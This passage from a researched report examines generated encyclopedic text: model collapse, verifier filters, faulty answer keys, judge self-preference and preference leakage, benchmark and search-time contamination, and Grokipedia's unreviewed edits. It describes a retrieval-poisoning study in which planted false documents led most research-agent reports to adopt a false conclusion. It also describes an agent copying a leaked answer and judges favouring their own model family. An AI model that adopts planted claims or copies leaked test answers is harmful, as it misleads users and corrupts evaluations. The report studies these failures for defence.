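In the replacement experiments, each new model gets information about the original data only through the previous model. A research model also reads the record and retrieved sources each time it writes. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses a setting closer to this, in which new real data keep arriving alongside synthetic data and all the data accumulate.

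An experiment with news summaries suggests that outside evidence helps prevent collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, repeatedly trained a small language model on its own summaries of real news articles. Without any filter, the model's score fluctuated around its starting level for 15 rounds. The articles probably helped keep the summaries from degrading, and retrieved pages might do the same for encyclopedia entries. But the score only measures word overlap with a human summary, so factual errors could increase without lowering it.

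A rough calculation shows how the error rate depends on the sources of the claims. Of the 80 claims in Ardley's article, 22 came from the model itself, 50 from retrieved pages and 8 from the record. Suppose developers regenerate the whole corpus many times, training each new model on the previous edition, and each edition adds new errors to 1% of claims. Old errors also return in claims that come from the model itself or from pages that earlier models wrote. If those claims are a share s of the total, the error rate approaches 1%/(1 − s).

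| Retrieved pages written by earlier models | Claims that can repeat an old error | Error rate after many editions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 80 | 1.4% |
| Half | 47 of 80 | 2.4% |
| All | 72 of 80 | 10% |

In a completely closed loop, the error rate would rise by about one percentage point per edition at first and wouldn't level off at a low value. The calculation overstates how often errors return, since a model rarely learns an error it has seen only once. But it shows that citing many pages offers little protection if earlier models wrote most of them. A provenance list would have to trace each claim to a human source or the original record, because a link to the latest page could hide the loop.

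Using several generators also helps only if they differ. If three models each independently miss a random 20% of the facts about a subject, all three will miss only 0.8% of the facts, compared with 20% if they all miss the same ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for diversity among models, though shared training data can limit it.

### Filters as a source of new information

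Developers can also bring in outside information by filtering the generated text before training on it. Yi and colleagues studied this in linear regression with a verifier that only accepts or rejects each sample. Training on the accepted samples gradually moves the model towards the verifier's belief, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". If sampling noise is negligible, each round multiplies the model's distance from that belief by at most ρ, a constant below 1.

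Suppose that the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 2, and ρ is 0.8. If a model's estimate starts at 10, it moves towards 2, which is a large improvement. If it starts at −3, it is almost exactly right after four rounds, then passes 0 and ends up near 2. A developer who saw only those four rounds would conclude that the filter worked perfectly.

Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. Each round, a verifier trained on up to 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the generated images. With the strongest verifier, the images after 40 rounds were nearly as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined. The improvement came from the real images used to train the verifier but not the generator.

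A judge model from the same family as the generator may have no such advantage. If both have learned the false claim that the clocks had brass dials, the judge will accept it and may reject a true statement about painted dials. Training on the filtered articles would then reinforce the error. A judge that compares each claim with a museum's unpublished files could correct it.

A stricter filter can increase a model's error, even with a perfect verifier. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that knows the exact error of every answer and accepts those below a threshold. When training updates all the model's parameters and the threshold is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round. But a strict threshold leaves fewer samples, and it can favour questions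 that the model already answers well. When training updates only some of the parameters, tightening the threshold can first reduce the error and then increase it.

For an encyclopedia, this selection could be as harmful as the errors it removes. If the filter accepts only claims it can confirm on the web, it will delete true but poorly documented claims about Ardley and keep nearly everything about famous people. Rare facts would then disappear faster than by chance.

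*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports uneven effects of this kind in a Llama model trained on generated mathematics problems. The model improved at some of its strong skills, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra. The proposed remedy is to generate problems for the weak skills, keep those on which the model gives several plausible but different answers, and use a stronger outside model to supply verified answers. This method raised a small Qwen model's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. The gain is modest, and mathematics answers are much easier to verify than encyclopedic biographies.

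### Whether collapse is a practical danger

Shumailov and colleagues consider collapse a serious threat to training on web data and want developers to preserve access to human-written text. Xie and Hu, who reviewed the countermeasures in a 2026 paper, also call it a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data. They recommend keeping human data in every round, recording where generated text came from, giving rare examples more weight and returning to an earlier model if variety falls. They suggest limiting synthetic data to 10% for medical, legal and financial uses and to 30–50% for instruction-following models. They cite no study for these limits, and a fixed percentage doesn't show whether the text is accurate or draws on new evidence.

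Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear that future models will be useless rests on unrealistic assumptions. Developers keep their existing data after training a model, and they filter it and add to it. Single-round experiments, in which a moderate share of rewritten text sped up pretraining, also count against the idea that any synthetic text harms training. Schaeffer and Kazdan helped produce some of the results on accumulating data that they rely on, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions.

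Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, a face-generating model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, while others said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that, in the simplest theory, developers could train trillions of generations before a model's output shrank to a single repeated result. Rare facts would disappear much sooner, which Schaeffer and colleagues agree is a real concern. This loss matters especially for a corpus made from obscure database records, because most of its value lies in facts that few other texts contain.

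*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model performing much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. That comparison doesn't suit this corpus, because that much human writing about Ardley and thousands of people like him doesn't exist. A developer would learn more by comparing a model trained on the generated articles with one trained on the original records and the sources behind them.

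## What happens when generated articles become test material

A developer needs a test to compare a model trained on generated articles with one trained on the original records. The cheapest way to make this test is to have a model write questions and answers from the articles. Four faults can distort the scores. The answer key may be wrong, one model family may write, take and grade the test, the test material may get into training data, and a model with web access may look up the answers.

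### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 40 of them. One of the 40 asks when the clockmaker Thomas Ardley went bankrupt and gives the answer as 1832, but the man who went bankrupt that year was a maltster of the same name. Model A is right 95% of the time and never gives the key's wrong answer. Model B is right on 94% of the questions with correct keys but gives the key's wrong answer on half of the other 40.

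| | Marks on 960 sound questions | Marks on 40 faulty questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 912 | 0 | 91.2% |
| Model B | 902 | 20 | 92.2% |

Model B scores one point higher, although it is less accurate. Even if it answered the other 20 faulty questions correctly, its accuracy would be only 92.2%.

If a share w of the keys is wrong, a model's score is

score = (1 − w) × a + w × r

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and r is how often it repeats a wrong key. If neither model ever repeated one, model A would stay ahead. With the values above, the ranking reverses once about 2% of the keys are wrong. A longer test doesn't help if the share of wrong keys stays the same.

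Model B could be the generator itself, a close relative, or a model trained on the generated articles. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain on tests they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote one mathematics test and one language-understanding test. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the seven models' average on the same test, then compared this ratio with the one on a human-made test. The ratios were higher on the models' own tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the seven averaged 60%, the mathematics gain would be about six percentage points.

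Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong answer keys by having each model write the answers to questions from human-made tests. This alone raised the ratios by 0.092 and 0.055. They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys, and the rest to the choice of topics and wording. The percentages are rough because the three effects add up to more than the total bias.

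Their remedy is to use several generators. Each sees the others' answers and reasoning before it finalizes its answer key, and the combined test gives less weight to generators whose results disagree with the overall ranking. This raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The method would probably help less with encyclopedic facts. A model can rework a mathematics problem from the question alone, but several models that found the same newspaper notice would agree on 1832.

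Automatic screening has the same weakness. *SearchGym* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to check, given a question and its proposed answer, whether the question contains a factual error, mixes languages or has an answer that changes over time. This would catch a question about Apple's current chief executive, but the prompt supplies no evidence for checking a question about Ardley.

A better method is to review the questions on which good models disagree with the key. Model A disagrees with it on 88 questions, the 48 it got wrong and all 40 with a faulty key. A person who checked those 88 carefully against sources could find every wrong key. Checking Model B's 78 disagreements would reveal only 20 of them. Reviewing only one model's disagreements would favour that model, so the developer should pool disagreements from several models and also check a random sample of questions on which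 they all agree with the key. Audit-then-score, the procedure from the DeepFact experiment, works similarly.

### When one model family writes, answers and grades

Many tests require prose answers and have no fixed answer key, so a judge model has to grade the answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or a related model's, higher than the quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a good model's own answers may deserve the higher rating.

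Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. The obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. By that measure, Qwen's judge favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi's judge was almost neutral. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the measure mostly reflected quality. The researchers therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge:

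preference for family f = support from f's judge − average support from the other judges

Yi's answers received 49.7% support from Yi's judge and 42.1% from the other three families' judges, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed some preference for their own answers, averaging 6.7 points. Controlling for human verdicts on some of the same answers didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it, since judges assigned about twice the probability per word to text from their own family as to text from other families.

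The judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which may hide some family preference. The models date from 2024, and stronger judges may be more consistent.

A judge that can't solve a hard question may pick its own wrong answer by chance, which can also look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses other judge models as the standard and finds that self-preference depends partly on writing style and on the judge's later training.

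The bias grows when the judge also wrote the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. Each model ranked itself first overall. The table compares each model's average rank on its own test with its rank on the other two models' tests.

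| Model | Places gained by writing the test | Places gained by writing and grading it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Repetitive writing was part of the cause. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and each model translated its own broken text better than rival models did. Xu and colleagues expect models to write with more variety in widely used languages. The advantage a model gets from writing the test should therefore be smaller for English articles, though the advantage from grading it may not be.

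### Preference leakage

A judge can also inflate the score of a student model that it has no obvious connection with, because the student trained on text from the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained students on the answers, and had the three models judge the students against each other.

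Their score compares a student's win rate under the related judge with its average under both judges. If each of two students won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text:

| Relation | Preference leakage score |
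|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training text | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output wrote it | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't always occur. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. When the effect did occur, it grew with the share of generated text in the training data, and the researchers found no share small enough to be safe.

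Style seems to explain much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82% of cases. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing did not reduce the bias in a separate comparison with human verdicts. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples worked better, lowering the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

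A developer who trains a model on Claude's encyclopedia articles should therefore not use Claude to grade that model's articles. Even without such training, developers should be cautious when the judge and the graded model come from the same family, as in *Wiki Live Challenge*, where the judge and the winning system were both Gemini models. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics questions, and short factual answers with a fixed key should also give a judge little opportunity to favor one model. For longer answers, the developer should use judges from several model families that did not write the corpus, show each pair of answers in both orders, and have people grade a sample.

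### Replacing human text with model text

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on what happens when model-written text enters test material. The first used Flores, a translation test made of Wikipedia sentences with human translations in many languages. The researchers kept the English sentences, replaced the translations in 11 other languages with ones by GPT-4o-mini, and scored three translation systems on both versions.

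The paper's design implies translation from English into the other languages, with GPT-4o-mini's sentences as the reference translations, but the paper doesn't state the direction outright. Its discussion refers to changes in the target language.

Scores rose in most cases. In French, the changes also reversed a ranking on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

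| System | BLEU with human references | BLEU with GPT-4o-mini's references |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's NLLB | 87.04 | 96.75 |
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 |

The reversal doesn't appear on BERTScore, which uses vectors to compare meaning. Helsinki-NLP led with both sets of references, 0.915 to 0.910 and then 0.942 to 0.937. Scores didn't always rise, and a third system's French BLEU fell from 68.33 to 65.93. The French scores are unusually high for BLEU, so the change in ranking deserves more attention than the scores themselves.

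The experiment shows that when generated articles are used as test material, a score based on wording can favour a system that writes like the generator. The researchers replaced every reference translation, but they estimate that language models have influenced only about 1% of Wikipedia's text in some categories, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. They also didn't test facts. A date or a name has few acceptable wordings, so an answer key made of short answers should be less affected than one made of model prose.

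The second experiment used articles from Wikinews, a sister project of Wikipedia, to test whether models can still find facts in revised text. Models wrote multiple-choice questions from the original articles, then revised the articles using separate prompts. The table shows the share of 1,857 of these questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly, averaged over articles from 2020 to 2024.

| Text supplied | Whole article | Three retrieved passages |
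|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 86.6% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.0% | 81.7% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 93.2% | 84.5% |

Revision by GPT-4o-mini made little difference, and the newer Gemini model lost less information than the older one. Some of the lost details were small but necessary for answering the questions. In one article, 11 March 2021 became March 2021, so the text no longer showed which day in March was correct.

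This experiment could detect such losses because the questions came from the original articles. If the researchers had written them from the revised versions, no question would have covered the missing day. Likewise, a test written from a generated article can't cover an event in Ardley's life that the article omits, however important the event was. The experiment didn't measure how a research model's additions affect answers, because the models in it only revised existing text.

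### Articles that reach the training data

A test also loses value when a model has trained on the questions, or on text that contains the answers. Developers often try to prevent this with an exact-match filter, which removes any training document that shares a long run of words with a test. This filter misses documents that give the answer in different words. For example, a training article might say "Ardley served his apprenticeship under Josiah Venn," which answers the test question "Which clockmaker trained Thomas Ardley of Shrewsbury?" but shares only the word "Ardley" with it.

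A filter that matched runs of two or three words would delete vast amounts of unrelated text. One that compared meaning might find the article about Ardley, but it would also flag any legitimate biography of him. Developers who rewrite web pages to improve their training data can also paraphrase a leaked test without noticing.

A model has to train on the articles if the test measures whether it learned the corpus, but that training would spoil a test of whether it can find or work out the answer. If an article is wrong, the score could also be misleading, because the model might learn the same error that appears in the answer key.

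Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions about the same material can reveal leakage. *JudgeAgent* (2025) deliberately trained models on questions from existing tests. The models' scores on those questions rose clearly, but their scores on extended versions rose much less. Yuan and colleagues found signs of real leakage. Some of their seven models did relatively worse on generated tests than on human-made ones, and the researchers attributed this to inflated scores on the human-made tests. In such cases, a new generated test can be fairer than an old human-made one.

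A canary string is a long random marker that the makers of a test put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and exclude any file that contains it. Testers can also give a model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file, though failure to complete it proves little.

Canary strings work only if developers look for them and they remain in copies of the text. A research model that reads a test page and writes an article from it will normally leave the string out. Putting a canary in every article would also signal to other developers that they shouldn't train on the corpus, even though it is meant as training data. The developer could instead reserve some subjects for testing and mark only those articles. Related subjects would have to either all be reserved or all be left for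 training, because an article about Josiah Venn might mention his apprentice Ardley.

A private test set offers stronger protection, since nobody can copy questions that have never been public. It doesn't hide facts that are available elsewhere, though. A tester who sends the questions to a company's model also has to trust the company not to keep them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. Test makers can reduce this problem by giving independent checkers access and publishing retired questions.

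Another remedy is to ask about facts that became known only after the model's training ended. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds such questions automatically from updated real-world knowledge. In the Wikinews experiment, GPT-4o-mini was given no text and correctly answered 80.0% of questions about 2022 and 66.7% of questions about 2024, which came after its training data ended. This approach suits news better than history, because the known facts about a clockmaker who died in 1858 rarely change. A museum could still use facts from newly catalogued files that it has not put online.

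### Answers found during the test

A research model can find a test's answers while taking it, even if none of them were in its training data. For *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues logged the pages that three Perplexity search agents retrieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions across many disciplines, the agents found copies of about 3.4% of the questions, with answers, on the dataset site Hugging Face. In one case, an agent abandoned its own calculation for the answer it had found.

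When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the overall score fell by only about half a point, which could still matter when comparing agents with similar scores. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, but the researchers did not check whether those agents found the answers elsewhere.

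In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The shares in the second column are calculated from their published counts.

| Test | Questions for which the agent found the answer | Correct just before finding it | Correct just after |
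|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 8% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 3% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 8% | 48% |

Accuracy jumps partly because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Several rows are also based on very few cases. On MedMCQA, which has the most cases, leaving out the questions with leaked answers would lower the agent's final score from 87.3% to about 85%.

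Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. There, the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious page, a gap that matches the reported figure. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two points of the gap. The rest could be due to chance or to the other 72 questions being easier.

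A high leakage rate also doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated scientific sources, found no leaked answers on the same questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from abstracts in the medical database PubMed.

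The PubMedQA result matters most for tests made from generated articles. If the article on Ardley is online, a search for his name may return it first. An agent that copies the article will match the answer key even where both are wrong, while one that reads the original newspaper notice and spots the maltster will be marked wrong.

The most reliable remedy is a sandbox, a fixed collection of pages that every agent searches instead of the open web. The developer can then remove copies of the test and the articles used to write it, while keeping the original sources. If the test has to use the open web, the developer should log every query and page. Blocking one site isn't enough, because copies spread to forums and exam-preparation sites. Restricting searches to pages older than the test also helps, although some pages lack the dates this requires.

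Recent questions offer some protection here too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether search agents search for answers or only confirm what they remember. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, three agents solved many questions on the older BrowseComp test in a few steps but needed far more rounds of searching on LiveBrowseComp.

### When generated test material is defensible

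Generated articles are safest as test material when the answer key doesn't depend on them. In an invented world such as the one in ContinuousBench, the records define every fact, so the key can come from the records instead of the articles.

A generated article can also serve as the passage in a reading test. If the question asks for the year of Ardley's bankruptcy according to the passage, 1832 is correct even if the passage is wrong. The developer first has to check that models can't answer without the passage. In the Wikinews experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered about 75% of the questions without any text, so most of them were poor tests of reading.

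Generated tests can also be good enough for rough comparisons, though a one-point lead on such a test means little. Xu and colleagues found that frontier models still ranked open models reliably when the differences in quality were large.

A test of real-world knowledge needs much more validation. For each question, a person should confirm the answer in a source that the generator did not write, and check that the source is about the right subject. That person should also reject questions with several defensible answers. Someone else should look for important facts that the articles omit and add questions about them.

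A thousand questions are few enough for people to check them all, which would take about 420 hours at DeepFact's 25 minutes per claim. Checkers would still miss some errors. If they removed 60% of the 40 wrong keys in the first example, 16 would remain, and model A's measured lead over model B would be only about 0.2 points, smaller than its true lead. The test's makers should publish an estimate of the remaining error rate and keep correcting the key when model answers or reader reports cast doubt on it.

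Rejecting every answer that checkers can't verify would mostly remove questions about people like Ardley, just as a strict filter removes facts about them from training text. A model could then score well and still be unreliable on the obscure subjects that make up most of the corpus. Reporting results separately for well-documented and poorly documented subjects would reveal this, provided that enough of the obscure questions remain. Keeping them may require someone to visit the archive to verify the answers.

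## Whether generated reference text is re-entering the sources

Generated text can mislead a later model or a human checker only if it reaches the sources they use. Researchers can measure how much generated text Wikipedia contains and how often chatbots cite a generated encyclopedia. Finding out what generated text has entered training data is much harder, because AI companies rarely publish what they train on.

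### How much of Wikipedia models have written

Huang and colleagues, who ran the Flores translation experiment, also estimated how much language models have changed Wikipedia's text. Models overuse certain words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", so if many such words become more common at once, the size of the increase suggests how much text models have written or revised.

The team first had GPT-4o-mini revise the opening sections of Featured Articles and measured how the frequency of each word changed. Suppose that "crucial" appears 100 times per million words in human text and 300 times after revision, a relative increase r of 2. If Wikipedia now has 102 per million, the two extra uses are 1% of the 200 that would appear if a model had revised everything. The full estimate combines many words:

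share = Σ (f_now − f_before) × f_before × r / Σ (f_before × r)²

f_before is a word's average frequency in 2018–2020, and f_now is its frequency in a later year. Common words that models strongly favour or avoid count the most.

By January 2025, the estimate was about 1% in some of the eight subject categories studied, but it depends on which words the formula uses. Huang and colleagues tried 800 combinations of thresholds for how common a word must be and how much models change its use. They kept the combinations that ranked in the top 250 both for how flat the 2018–2022 estimates were and for how well a straight line fit them, then subtracted any remaining trend from the later estimates. This selection is lenient, and five yearly snapshots are very few for fitting a trend. The researchers acknowledge that other words or texts give different results.

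The 1% estimate could mean that models thoroughly revised 1% of the text or lightly revised much more of it, so it isn't a share of articles. The estimate will be too low if editors delete the telltale words, and too high if people have picked those words up from chatbots. Most changes in Wikipedia's style since 2023 match what models do to a text. But the passive voice has become more common, and models use it less, so something besides models must also be changing the prose.

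Brooks and colleagues at Princeton used AI-text detectors to estimate that about 5% of roughly 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were written with AI. Pangram flagged a similar share, 5.8%, of the new articles by Wiki Education's participants. Such figures depend heavily on how often detectors wrongly flag human-written articles. If 150 articles in a sample of 3,000 are flagged, a 1% false-positive rate would mean that about 30 of them were written by humans. At a 3% rate, more than half would be.

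The 5% and 1% estimates are compatible because the 5% comes from detectors run only on new articles. If new articles made up 3% of the encyclopedia and models wrote 5% of them, the model-written ones would be 0.15% of the total. Most of a 1% effect would then have to come from edits to older articles. Both estimates are well out of date, and the current share could be quite different.

### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

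In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) counted citations in a large database of prompts and AI systems' answers kept by Ahrefs, a company that sells web search data. The answers cited Grokipedia 356,200 times and Wikipedia 24,914,778 times, about 70 times as often. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The gap is wider in ordinary search traffic, where Law estimates that Wikipedia gets about 1,600 times as many page views.

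Law also reports 0.48 citations per page for Grokipedia and 6.69 for Wikipedia. These rates count only the pages that Ahrefs had crawled, which for Grokipedia was 737,930. Dividing instead by the roughly 5.6 million articles Grokipedia had by early 2026 would lower its rate to about 0.06.

In an earlier Ahrefs count, relayed by the web vendor Webtree Online, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in its answers to about 263,000 of 13.6 million prompts (1.9%). It cited Wikipedia about 2.9 million times, only about 11 times as often. The 1.9% may not hold for ordinary conversations, since it depends on which prompts are in the database. The Grokipedia citations were spread over about 95,000 pages, fewer than three per page on average, so a spot check of the most popular articles would miss most of what ChatGPT was citing.

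In January 2026, The Guardian also reported that GPT-5.2 frequently cited Grokipedia. The Verge reported that Google's, Microsoft's and Perplexity's assistants used it for niche or very specific questions. Readers have the fewest other sources to compare on such questions. These reports and counts cover ordinary chatbot and search answers. Research models read many more pages per question, so they could cite Grokipedia at a higher or lower rate.

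Programs may also generate many of Grokipedia's page views. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the site's own counter shows over 83 million views of the Barack Obama article since the launch. Similarweb, a traffic analysis firm, estimates that the entire site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, or about 80 million a year at that rate. Views and visits are different measures, but people alone seem unlikely to have produced both numbers, so either programs account for many of the views or one of the figures is wrong.

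A citation shows that a system retrieved a page while answering, not that a developer trained a model on it. In a Lawfare interview, Renée DiResta, who studies online information at Georgetown University, asked whether Grokipedia's text is entering training data but left the question open. One test would be to turn off a model's search and ask it about an invented detail that appears only in Grokipedia. If the model repeated the detail, it would very likely have trained on the page or a copy. Failing to repeat it wouldn't rule that out, since models seldom learn a fact from a single article.

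### Corrections that nobody reviewed

Readers can change Grokipedia only by highlighting a passage and suggesting an edit, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Grok was mostly reviewing its own suggestions, so few changes drew on a human reader's knowledge.

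Decisions on suggested edits to Grokipedia stopped in late April. DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had waited more than six weeks. They submitted an easy one themselves, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it went into the same queue. They then searched for the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles using the site's search box, which suggests the most-viewed matching pages. They found over 300,000 pages, and 34,519 of them had at least one suggested edit. Of the 225,496 suggestions on those pages, none had been decided in the past three months and 13,002 were still in review. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

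The sample favours popular pages, but the page of a second-division football club was stuck too. Spam is an unlikely cause, because 97% of the suggestions were factual corrections and Grok had accepted about three-quarters of these before the halt. The halt alone doesn't explain the backlog of 13,002 suggestions. About 216 new suggestions arrived each week after April, or only about 3,000 by early August. If the backlog and weekly figures are right, most of the backlog was there before the halt.

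The log of earlier corrections had also become unreliable. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles on 14 March, and the log then relabelled many approved edits as rejected because it could no longer find the highlighted passages. The page on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. An auditor who relied on this log would underestimate how often Grok had accepted corrections.

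On 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was again checking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. For about five months before that, people could not get false statements about themselves corrected through Grokipedia, while chatbots could still cite those statements.

### Research models and a false document

An error in an online encyclopedia would do less harm if research models checked it against better sources. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether they do. For each of 100 research tasks, the team chose one false conclusion and had a model write documents that supported it. The documents varied in style and in how reputable their supposed publisher was. Five models with web search checked each document, and the team kept only those that all five judged misleading. People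 separately confirmed that every conclusion was false.

The team added these documents to the material that two open-source research systems could retrieve in a closed test, so nothing false went onto the public web. Without the documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With one document, a little over half did, on average across both systems and three language models. Adding more documents made little difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the conclusion in about a quarter of its reports with one document and about half with three. The team had to give Gemini the documents as local sources, which may have made it rely on them more.

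The three language models that ran the open systems were also among the five checkers. They had rejected every one of these documents when asked to check them, but often accepted their conclusions during a long research task. The systems did worst when the document arrived just before they wrote the report, with little research left that could contradict it.

Telling the system to verify its evidence and having a second agent check the finished report each helped, but neither removed the problem. With one model, using both defences worked slightly worse than using either alone. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the second agent searched the same material and could find the false document again.

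These rates can't be applied directly to Grokipedia. Each test document argued for one conclusion on the exact question being researched, and none imitated an encyclopedia. Errors in an encyclopedia are more often in side details. A research model would come across any given error less often, but might have less reason to check it.

### How an invented claim gains a second source

Suppose the generated article on the clockmaker Thomas Ardley says he went bankrupt in 1832. A chatbot repeats this, and a local-history blogger copies it from the chatbot without crediting it. When a research model next updates the article, it finds the blog and cites it. A checker now sees that the article and the blog agree, but both claims come from the same mistake about a maltster.

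If the second page is copied from the first, it should add nothing to the checker's confidence. If the checker starts at 50%, and a page is four times as likely to state the claim when it is true as when it is false, one page raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent page would raise it to 94%, but a copy leaves it at 80%. To tell a copy from an independent page, the checker has to know which page came first. A complete edit history would usually show that, but Grokipedia's log can't be relied on to do so.

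Reporters and researchers have documented parts of the path by which generated reference text re-enters the sources. PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's wording differs from Wikipedia's, the new text often has no reference or has one that doesn't support it. Grokipedia has cited conversations with its own chatbot, as in its article on Guy Verhofstadt, and other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia.

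In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a related case. Grokipedia's first entry on her said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. She says that this is false and originated in the "Twitter Files" (a series of reports based on the company's internal documents), and that Grokipedia's source was the commentator Mike Benz. People had made the claim before any model did, and Grokipedia gave it one more apparent source. For the sourcing to become circular, someone would have to repeat the claim on Grokipedia's authority, and Grokipedia would then have to cite that person.

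### Wikipedia's ban

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers accepted a policy that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) says the previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change, and the great majority supported it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, was worried about AI agents that can edit around the clock. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

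Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing, as long as it adds no content. They may also use machine translation from other language editions if they know the language well enough to check the result. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that translators are also supposed to check the original article's sources. Without that check, generated text from an edition that has no ban could enter English Wikipedia as a translation. German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February.

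Enforcing the ban is difficult. The policy warns editors not to remove text for its style alone, because some people write the way models do. Since 24 September, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned anyone who pastes text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata, but the warning doesn't appear if the metadata is lost before the text is pasted.

The estimates from Princeton and from Huang and colleagues also can't show whether the ban works, because both predate it. A better test would be to run the same detector on articles created before and after March 2026, and have people check some of the articles it doesn't flag. Without the human check, a fall in the detected share might only mean that editors had learned to disguise generated text. David Lovett, an experienced editor whom Adair interviewed, thinks the rule isn't strict enough.

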